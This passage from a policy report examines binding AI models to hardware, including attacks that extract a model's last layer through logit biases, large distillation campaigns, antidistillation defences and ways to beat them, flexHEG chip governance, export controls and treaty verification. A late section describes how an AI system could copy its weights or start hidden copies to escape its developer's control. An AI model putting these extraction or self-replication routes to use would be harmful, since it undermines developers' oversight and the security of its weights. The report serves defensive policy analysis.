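The vocabulary is much longer than the list. In one Llama model, $h$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every possible $z$ is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of $W$. An attacker sends random prompts and collects the scores. After the first 4,096 sets of scores, every new set is a combination of those already collected. The attacker finds $h$ by counting the sets collected before this happens.

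A standard matrix calculation then gives $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown mixing matrix. $G$ can't be determined from the scores, because weights $WG$ and internal numbers $G^{-1}g$ would produce the same $z$.

OpenAI's interface didn't show all the scores. It returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The team added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, $R$. For each boosted token $i$,

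$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where $y$ is the reported log-probability. Working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gives every score relative to $R$.

With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the last layer of two small models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, except for the unknown mixing. For two versions of GPT-3.5, it found only $h$, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

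In the Llama example, the last layer holds 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because the functions between layers aren't linear. They noted that rounded weights might help an attacker find $G$, since few choices of $G$ would put every weight on an allowed value, but finding the right one is very hard in general.

### Training a student on the answers

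Distillation doesn't need the weights or even the architecture. The attacker collects prompts, records the answers of the original model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the teacher's $t$-th token. The loss falls as the student gives a higher probability to what the teacher wrote.

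The student model is rarely trained from scratch. *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences against distillation, assumes an attacker who starts with a capable open model of 7 billion weights and improves it using answers from a teacher model of 14 billion weights.

Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, are especially useful. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the student learns from them how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

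### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes proxy services that resell access to Claude and replace each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three companies, redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

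The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are about twelve times as large:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
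| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. But not every exchange in the table became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

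On 30 September, OpenAI also reported a distillation campaign against its models, involving more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group to Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also covers newer claims, based largely on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied OpenAI's flagship model.

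*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

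Almost all these figures come from the companies that lost the data, and outsiders can't check them against server logs. The companies also have a commercial interest, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. But there is independent evidence that the practice is common. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from US models had spread from research into industry. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

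### How close the copy comes

Carlini and colleagues distinguish the goal of matching a model's accuracy on some kind of task from the goal of reproducing its behavior on every input. Distillation mainly achieves the first. A student model trained on a million coding answers may write code well without learning the teacher's medical knowledge. According to The Straits Times, distillation preserves selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

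The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This gap is a rough measure of how much the distillation campaigns could have helped, but it doesn't distinguish their effect from that of the companies' own research.

A student model may also learn skills outside the subjects of the prompts. Anthropic says its own experiments produced students that could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training data contained little about either, but it gives no scores. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 may be a real case. A US government centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Zhipu had used at least two American models to prepare for it, but nobody outside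 the company knows how much they contributed.

The student probably won't inherit the teacher's safeguards, because an attacker has no reason to collect refusals.

A student model can go beyond imitating its teacher. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. A student trained on grades can learn from its own attempts and might find better solutions than the teacher's. OpenAI told a US House committee in February that Chinese developers now combine artificial training data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferred answers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

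### A fast chip with nobody watching

Suppose a buyer owns a chip that runs a secret model at 17,000 tokens per second, the speed Taalas claims for HC1. In one day it produces

$$17{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.47 \text{ billion tokens}$$

At that rate, 100 billion tokens take 68 days on one chip or a week on ten. A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2.5 kilowatts, so it uses about 410 kilowatt-hours in that week, which cost about $60 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's upper figure for inference in 2024, the same output would have cost $500,000. The buyer also has to pay for the chips, but can keep using them.

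Training the student is affordable too. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so a student with 8 billion weights needs

$$6 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 10^{11} = 4.8 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 64 of them finish in a little over two days.

The chip would be slower in practice, because it also has to process prompts and slows down in long conversations. HC1's model isn't worth distilling, since it is already public. To run a frontier model, a buyer would need dozens of different chips.

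Still, owning the hardware would make imitation much easier. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, which is only a guess, ten such chips could produce as much text in about ten days. The chips' owner also needs no accounts, whereas Alibaba needed thousands of fake ones and lost many of them to bans. Because the chips run offline, the developer never sees the prompts.

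### Returning only tokens

A chip can select each token internally and output only the token's ID number. A fixed circuit can enforce this without any connection to the developer. This largely prevents the attack on the last layer, provided that users also can't bias the scores. If they could, the buyer could adjust the biases until the chip selected a different token, and work out the scores from those adjustments. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per score with this method. For the Llama example, that comes to 485 million queries, or about eight hours at 17,000 per second.

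Withholding logit biases and token probabilities deprives honest users of useful features. Programmers use the biases to keep a model's output in a required format, and the probabilities can help them spot low-confidence answers. Withholding both also does little against distillation, which can work from the text alone.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's interface also returned a coded reference that let Claude continue its earlier reasoning in the next request. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

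An offline device could avoid this weakness by keeping the reasoning in its own memory and erasing it after each session. But it can't easily stop the buyer from asking for the reasoning as part of the answer. Alibaba did this by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, that search would take about 12 minutes on the buyer's fast chip, and nobody could ban the buyer for it.

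Hidden reasoning makes it harder for honest users to check an answer or find out where the model went wrong.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes a gentler option: rewriting the reasoning so that a student model learns less from it but it still leads to the same answer. If a second model does the rewriting, the device has to hold that model too. The paraphrasing model in *DistillGuard* is half the size of the teacher, so including it on a hardwired chip would take roughly 50% more silicon.

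### Adding noise

Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher favour tokens that are expected to harm a student's training. It uses a small stand-in student to predict which tokens those are. At the strongest setting that Libon and colleagues consider usable, the teacher loses about 20% of its accuracy and the student loses about 40%.

The team then tested simple ways for an attacker to get around the defence. Deleting repeated passages from the answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three mildest settings, sending twice as many queries and asking again when an answer was wrong almost cancelled the defence. Making every answer begin with the word "First" recovered about five percentage points more, though Anthropic has removed this option from its newer models. The experiments used small models and school mathematics, so noise might work differently on a frontier model.

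A device could add such noise offline, but honest users would also get worse answers and have to retry. On the fast chips above, doubling the queries takes the attacker only another week.

Targeted changes to answers should affect honest users less. NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) shift the model's internal values to change its writing style when a query looks malicious. They report that this consistently harms models trained on the answers, adds little delay and leaves most answers correct. But the device has to detect malicious queries, and the buyer of an offline device can keep rewording prompts until they go undetected.

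### Query limits and monitoring

A tamper-resistant counter can limit a chip's use offline, though a daily limit also needs a clock the owner can't reset. Suppose a chip allows 10 million tokens a day, about ten minutes of use at full speed. Collecting 100 billion tokens would take one chip 27 years, but a buyer with 1,000 chips could do it in ten days. Copying a narrow skill takes far less data. DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges, at 1,000 tokens each, would take one chip 15 days. The limit would also exclude businesses that bought the chip to process large amounts of text quickly.

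Monitoring has the best reported results of any countermeasure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it calls the evidence early. The methods include restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, a classifier that blocks suspicious requests, and account bans.

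According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, fewer than 0.1% of the classifier's decisions are false alarms. If that means it wrongly blocks at most one legitimate request in a thousand, a business that sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten blocked. The Tribune reports that Anthropic bills persistent abusers for blocked requests and has given up significant revenue.

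Most of this doesn't work offline. A device can run a fixed classifier, but it can't compare its owner's prompts with those on other devices, and it needs an update when attackers find a way round it. A developer could require the device to send a log of its queries before it gets its next permit to run. The device would then need a regular connection, and a customer who had bought it to keep confidential data on site would have to show the developer its users' prompts.

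## What hardware-bound models would mean for the spread of AI capabilities

Monitoring is one of several ways for a developer to keep control of a model that others use, and each makes those users more dependent on the developer. The table compares five ways of giving others a model. Counting copies matters to anyone who wants to limit how many people have a dangerous capability.

| | Can others copy it? | Can others modify it? | Can the developer monitor its use? | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the developer count the copies? |
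|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access over a network | Not the weights | Only as the developer allows | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, because it runs them all |
| Encrypted weights on the customer's machines | Only by breaking the TEE | Only as the approved software allows | If the software reports back | Yes, by refusing the key at the next start | Yes, from its key releases |
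| Hardwired chip | Only with a laboratory or an insider | Not the main weights, but adapters can change its behaviour | Not if it runs offline | Not unless the chip needs a permit | Yes, from factory records |
| Sealed module | Only by defeating the tamper protection | Only as the module allows | If the module reports back | If the module needs a permit | Yes, from factory records |

The last three rows apply only while the protection works. If one customer extracts the weights and publishes them, the model moves to the first row permanently. A developer can also start with network access and publish the weights later, but can't restrict access again once the weights are public.

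### Hardwired chips can't multiply, but nobody can recall them

Anyone who wants to misuse a hardwired model needs a physical chip and can't just copy one from a friend, as *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post about Taalas, points out. If everyone who has a model file passes it to one other person each day, a million people have it after 20 days. Making a million hardwired chips would take a factory roughly 16,000 standard 300 mm wafers, even if every chip worked, because only about 63 chips the size of HC1 fit on each wafer. Few factories in the world could fill that order, and any that could would notice it.

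Once the chip leaves the factory, it has most of the drawbacks of open weights. There is no central record of its use, and the manufacturer can't recall it or repair the model. A prompt that gets past the safeguards will probably keep working for as long as the chip does. The manufacturer could offer an adapter that fixes the problem, but an owner who wants to use the flaw won't install it. Safety testing therefore has to happen before manufacture, and *AI baked into silicon* notes that today's tests are far from comprehensive.

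Adapters can also remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Keeping the main weights out of reach therefore gives little protection if customers can still train adapters on top of them.

Training an adapter normally requires the main weights, because the training software has to calculate how each change affects the output. Buyers of HC1 can get these weights because Llama's are public. The buyer of a chip with a secret model would have to try random changes to the adapter and keep the ones that led to fewer refusals. This is much less efficient, but a chip that produces 17,000 tokens per second allows many attempts. The adapter is a small file that anyone can share, so one skilled person could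 unlock every chip of that type unless the chips check for the developer's signature.

How much this matters depends on the model. *AI baked into silicon* argues that the cheapest chips will spread most widely but be the least capable, so they are unlikely to give meaningful help with a pathogen. It presents someone buying a few thousand cheap devices for a disinformation campaign as a greater concern. But one HC1 already produces enough text each day for 29 million 50-token posts. A propagandist would run out of convincing accounts long before running out of text, so the extra chips would add little.

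### A state buys a million chips

*AI baked into silicon* also suggests that a country could buy a million chips carrying a model adapted to its language and culture. A million chips like HC1 would draw about 250 megawatts in ten-card servers and produce 17 billion tokens per second, enough to give 340 million people 50 tokens per second each at the same time. Few countries need that much output from a small model, so a larger one would make more sense. Taalas's next generation would need 34 chips for each copy of DeepSeek R1, so a million chips would make about 29,000 copies. If each copy were as fast as HC1, they could serve 10 million people at once at that rate.

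The state mainly gains a model that no foreign company or government can switch off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign person. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the order came in an unpublished letter, days after the models' release. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions. A foreign hospital system that relied on either model would have had to find a replacement on the day of the order. Hardwired chips already in the country would have kept working, and patients' data would have stayed there.

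The state's autonomy lasts only until the chips need replacing, because it has to buy spares or a new generation from the same seller. It can't use the chips to train a model or to run a different one. If the model is secret, the state also can't inspect its weights. If the seller had trained the model to behave differently when its input contained a certain phrase, the state's tests would probably miss it.

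The seller keeps control over how many chips exist and who gets the next model. *AI baked into silicon* adds that the chips can't run models built for military purposes. This is a weak limit, because an army can use a general model to translate intercepted messages or write software.

The seller is also unlikely to keep the weights secret from a determined state, which would have a million samples to practise on and could probably afford the laboratory work. A state that extracted the weights could run the model on its own GPUs without the safeguards.

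The model would age quickly. Estimates put open models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the seller orders the chips on the day it releases a closed model, and they arrive two months later, the buyer has two to six months before an open model is as good. A million chips would probably take longer to deliver, leaving the buyer less time. Once an open model catches up, the chips' remaining advantages are speed, low power use and independence. These may be enough for administrative work or help in clinics, where old chips would stay useful according to *AI baked into silicon*, but not for research at the frontier.

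Ageing also reduces the harm from a leak, since a thief gains little from a secret model once free ones match it. But a model that can help design a dangerous virus can still do so after better models come out. A seller would have to judge the risk over the whole life of the chips, including the years after the state sells them second-hand.

### FlexHEG: weights that never leave governed chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to preserve some control over an AI chip after it is sold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it, encrypt it or block it. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets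 and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

A flexHEG resembles a secure weight module, but it surrounds a general-purpose AI chip that can also train models. Its rules are software, so whoever writes them can change them without building new hardware.

The rule that matters most for the spread of models appears in the team's earlier report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). It would work roughly like this:

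1. During training, the guarantee processors record how much computation has gone into the model.
2. Once the total passes a threshold, they refuse to let the weights off the chip unencrypted.
3. When the developer wants to move the model, they encrypt the weights with keys that only other governed chips can use.
4. The receiving device decrypts the weights inside its own enclosure and applies whatever rules come with the model.

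A powerful model would then never exist as an ordinary file, even on the machines that trained it.

The developer could allow every governed chip in the world to decrypt the model. Anyone with such a chip could then run the model freely and privately, but nobody could remove its safeguards. The developer could instead limit decryption to particular chips, such as those of a paying customer. Petrie and colleagues expect companies to choose this second option more often.

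The 2024 report proposes that each update to the chips' rules carry signatures from at least $k$ of $n$ authorised parties, which could be states. If $k = 3$ and $n = 5$, any three parties can approve a change or, by refusing to sign, block one. The chips would stop working if they went too long without an update, perhaps three months, so a deadlock could shut down everyone's hardware. To prevent this, the chips could fall back on a permanent basic rule, such as a limit on how many of them can work together.

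The rule's weak point is that a model needs to escape only once. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that secretly training a large model would require tampering with many chips, whereas extracting a finished one may require only one. They suggest that inspectors take one new device in a thousand and examine it thoroughly. The chance of finding at least one of $m$ sabotaged devices is then

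$$1 - 0.999^{m}$$

The chance that sampling catches at least one sabotaged device is 63% if there are a thousand of them, but 0.1% if there is only one. Sampling is therefore a good defence against large-scale cheating but almost useless against a leak, which can come from a single device. Preventing leaks has to depend on the enclosure and on other checks at the factory.

Nobody has shown that the enclosure would withstand tampering. A memo on the design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still described flexHEGs as conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

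### What this would require of existing chips

An ordinary GPU has no guarantee processor, so a model trained on ordinary GPUs starts as an ordinary file with no hardware lock. Before the rule could protect anything, developers would have to move their training to governed chips, and their customers would need governed chips to run the models.

Retrofitting could speed this up. The 2024 report suggests that manufacturers could give H100s new firmware and a tamper-evident enclosure. In the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Both would be weaker than the full design. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors discover later that someone opened it, which is useful for enforcing a limit on training but too late to prevent the theft of weights.

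Governments would also have to keep track of the chips they couldn't replace, or somebody could use them to train a powerful model outside the system. Aarne and Petrie propose using manufacturers' records to take a census of chips, then recalling some of them for retrofitting. They think the census could cover nearly all chips, because a few large companies own most of those in data centres. It couldn't rule out a secret government facility, however.

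*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that older chips would run for years without any controls, and compares this to the gradual phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals. If every new chip were governed and the world's computing power doubled each year, ungoverned chips would provide half of that power after one year and an eighth after three. This falling share is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chips would still exist and better training methods let their owners do more with them each year.

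Aarne and Petrie would exempt gaming GPUs because recalling them is impractical and few people could gather enough to train a frontier model. But running a frontier model takes far fewer GPUs than training one. Sixteen gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each would have just enough memory for the weights of a 500 GB model. The exemption is therefore safe only as long as no powerful model leaks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this when they argue that owners of such cards would be unlikely to get the weights.

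### US export controls on weights and chips

The United States briefly had a rule that controlled weights directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. It also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. BIS would normally refuse a licence except for favoured destinations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 of these besides the United States, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

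At six operations per weight per token, a model with a trillion weights reaches $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used

$$6 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 15 \times 10^{12} = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. BIS believed that no existing model had reached it.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. Each release of a larger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

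The rule also gave companies a legal reason to invest in the kind of hardware this report describes. Petrie and colleagues note that from 2026 it would have required approved operators who ran controlled models in less trusted countries to make the weights accessible only through a narrow interface, so that even on-site employees couldn't steal them.

None of this applied in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule burdened industry and had offended second-tier countries (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

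BIS formally rescinded the framework in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rescission covers the country tiers and the programme for approved data centres. The control on weights was part of the framework, so it appears to have been rescinded too. The June order to Anthropic shows that the government can still restrict a particular model by letter.

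The new rule covers chips, and especially their rental. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced US chips but had been renting them in data centres elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the United States already required licences for shipping advanced chips to about 40 countries. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list.

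The threshold for rented computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 400 trillion operations per second each, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. But seven H100s can hold a model with a trillion 4-bit weights, so 750 could run about 100 copies. The limit therefore seriously hinders training a frontier model but does little to stop someone from using a stolen or published one.

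The rule may not survive unchanged. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to restrict remote access. Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly give BIS that authority.

These controls are poorly suited to hardwired chips, because processing performance measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, not which model it contains. BIS multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. HC1 would score about 1,100 at 4 bits or 4,400 at 16 bits if its claimed speed is its maximum, compared with about 16,000 for an H100. A chip with a modest score could hold a very capable model, so a government that wanted to control such exports would have to assess the model as well as the chip.

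### If open models are only months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a somewhat larger gap. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, Mondaq reports, and in July judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. On these figures, perfect protection of a closed model would delay others by about half a year, after which anyone could download a similar model with no hardware lock.

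Binding can't change this, because it works only for developers who want to restrict their models. Customers who dislike the restrictions can also use other models. According to Mondaq, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, by mid-2026.

A few months could still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can use the time to help others fix them before criminals get a similar tool. Aarne and Petrie argue more broadly that those with the most computing power will keep the most capable models and can use them to defend everyone else. That depends on the defenders acting quickly. Hospitals and small companies often take longer than four months to update their software, and defences against biological weapons take years.

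The size of the gap also depends partly on security. If thieves could take each new model on the day of its release, there would be no gap. Stronger protection might widen the gap a little, but the gap already exists with fairly weak protection, and distillation would continue.

Binding is therefore much better at preventing the theft of a particular model than at stopping a capability from spreading. Stopping the spread would require developers to stop publishing open models, which depends on politics rather than hardware.

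### Who controls the hardware

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a governed alternative can make matters worse. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%, and only 30 countries host public cloud centres with GPUs. Everyone else can rent access from abroad or download open weights. If governments blocked those downloads, users would turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, according to the paper. By December 2025, US prosecutors had already broken up a smuggling network that had shipped at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

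The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. Smuggling shows that some buyers evade controls, but the controls may still have reduced the total. The paper's concern about dependence is nonetheless hard to dismiss, particularly after the June order. FlexHEG could make the dependence worse, because NVIDIA designs most frontier chips and TSMC makes them. One company's cooperation, or one government's pressure on it, could determine who can run advanced AI.

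The United States has already used access to chips for commercial ends. In August 2025, it let NVIDIA and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have required foreign owners of the largest AI clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Companies could also benefit from binding models to hardware. A carmaker could use a device lock to exclude independent repair shops, and a manufacturer whose devices contain a frozen model can sell customers a better model the following year.

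Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused. They propose designs that anyone can inspect and rules that several rival states must approve. Their chips could also report on compliance without being able to block anything. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that completely distrusted each other could each build their own guarantee processor, and the device would work only with approval from both.

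These measures would protect the states that hold signing keys. A small country without a key would depend on a committee instead of on Washington, which would probably be an improvement but would not make it autonomous. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes giving regional bodies such as the African Union a role in checking compliance. That would help only if those bodies could also stop the larger powers from shutting down a member's chips.

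A hardwired chip without a permit system avoids this problem because nobody can control it after delivery. That lack of control makes the chip risky to export but attractive to a country worried about a foreign off-switch.

### Could a model copy itself to other machines?

Some researchers worry that an AI system acting on its own could copy its weights to machines its developer doesn't control. The UK AI Security Institute tested the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025), using 20 groups of tasks such as obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a server, and keeping a copy running. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and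 to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving quickly. Those models are now old, so current ones can probably do at least as much.

Binding a model to hardware blocks the copying of its weights. A model running on a hardwired chip has no main weight file to send anywhere. If the weights are encrypted, a model that took over the host computer would have an administrator's control of the software but no physical access to the machine. The cheap attacks on TEEs need physical access, so the model would have to trick or pay a person to carry them out. The hardware therefore protects the weights better against the model than against the customer who owns the machine.

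*The Open-Weight Paradox* would go further and require the most capable models to run only as registered instances, so that nobody could secretly start a second one. It cites two research systems that prevent cloning of protected programs. One of them, Keyfort, has a reported migration time of 0.7 seconds, but only for programs with up to 16 KB of data. A 500 GB model is about 30 million times larger, so those results are weak evidence of how the approach would work for a frontier model.

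With flexHEG, how far a model can spread depends on which chips can decrypt its weights. If every governed chip can, the model could still spread from one to another, though each copy would keep its safeguards. Allowing only specified chips to decrypt the weights would prevent this.

A model might also not need to copy its own weights elsewhere. It could use stolen accounts to start more copies of itself on its developer's servers, where the developer could at least find them and shut them down. Or it could rent a server, download an open model that is a few months behind, and give it the same goals and notes. Binding weights to hardware wouldn't prevent either. It also can't help on the machines used to train the model, where a developer first runs its newest systems and often gives them access to its own code.

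## What hardware-bound models would let inspectors verify

Countries that agreed to limit AI would want evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement. Suppose two states agreed that certain data centres would run only approved models. Each would want to check four things about the other's chips:

1. *Identity*: which model runs on which machines.
2. *Integrity*: that nobody has changed the model since its approval.
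3. *Exclusivity*: that the chips can't train a new model or run a different one.
4. *Quantity*: how many such chips exist, and whether the other side has declared them all.

Tying a model to hardware could help with each of these. But most published proposals focus on programmable chips, so much of the case for hardwired chips and sealed modules is inferred from how they work rather than based on tested inspection procedures.

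### Why programmable chips are hard to check

A GPU can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that any suitable chip can do any computation, so an outsider can learn little about a data centre's use from its size and equipment. It is especially hard to establish that a data centre only runs models and never trains them. A single hidden training run would disprove the claim, so inspectors have to rule out every way of hiding one. The owner also has good reasons not to show them everything, since the machines may hold secret weights, customers' data or military work.

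Inspectors could look for indirect signs of training. Large-scale training links thousands of chips with fast connections, while efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The same paper rates limiting connections between servers as highly feasible within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful, citing research on training with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether these methods can keep working for frontier models, but a treaty meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on their failing.

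Inspectors can also use software to guess what a machine is doing from its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. At that accuracy, a classifier would mislabel about 500 jobs a day at a site that ran 10,000, even if nobody tried to disguise one.

### A signed identity for the loaded model

Attestation offers more direct evidence. A TEE can hash the weights it has loaded and sign the hash together with the measurement of its software. Harack and colleagues call this hash a model fingerprint. Inspectors could test a model once, record its fingerprint and compare that with signed reports from every machine, without seeing the weights at each site.

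A hash identifies an exact file, not what the model can do. Hashes work well for a list of approved models, because any altered version no longer matches the list. They are nearly useless for a list of banned models, because a violator could avoid a match by changing one weight. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also leans towards a list of approved models, though its reason is that nobody can reliably rule out that an untested model has a dangerous ability.

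*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a strict version of this idea. An international authority would certify particular operations, such as inference with a 70-billion-weight Llama model on one type of NVIDIA server, and issue the code for them. The chips would run only that code, perhaps enforced by a flexHEG, so inspectors could verify both which model a chip was running and that it was running nothing else.

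Scher lists restricting chips to approved models as one of 28 ways to check compliance, but ranks it last of the five that involve monitoring declared chips. Chipmakers keep much of their hardware and software secret, which makes it hard to get convincing evidence from a chip about which model it is running. The closest precedent, the digital rights management that film and music companies use to prevent copying, has a poor record.

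O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas under an agreement the user may be the attacker. The TEE.fail team has already passed off one computer's genuine attestation as another's. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that the parties would inspect the hardware together and then monitor it continuously. The machines could also answer cryptographic challenges every few seconds, which would make it hard to take one apart unnoticed. But AI chips often break down, so a missing answer wouldn't prove that someone had tampered with the machine.

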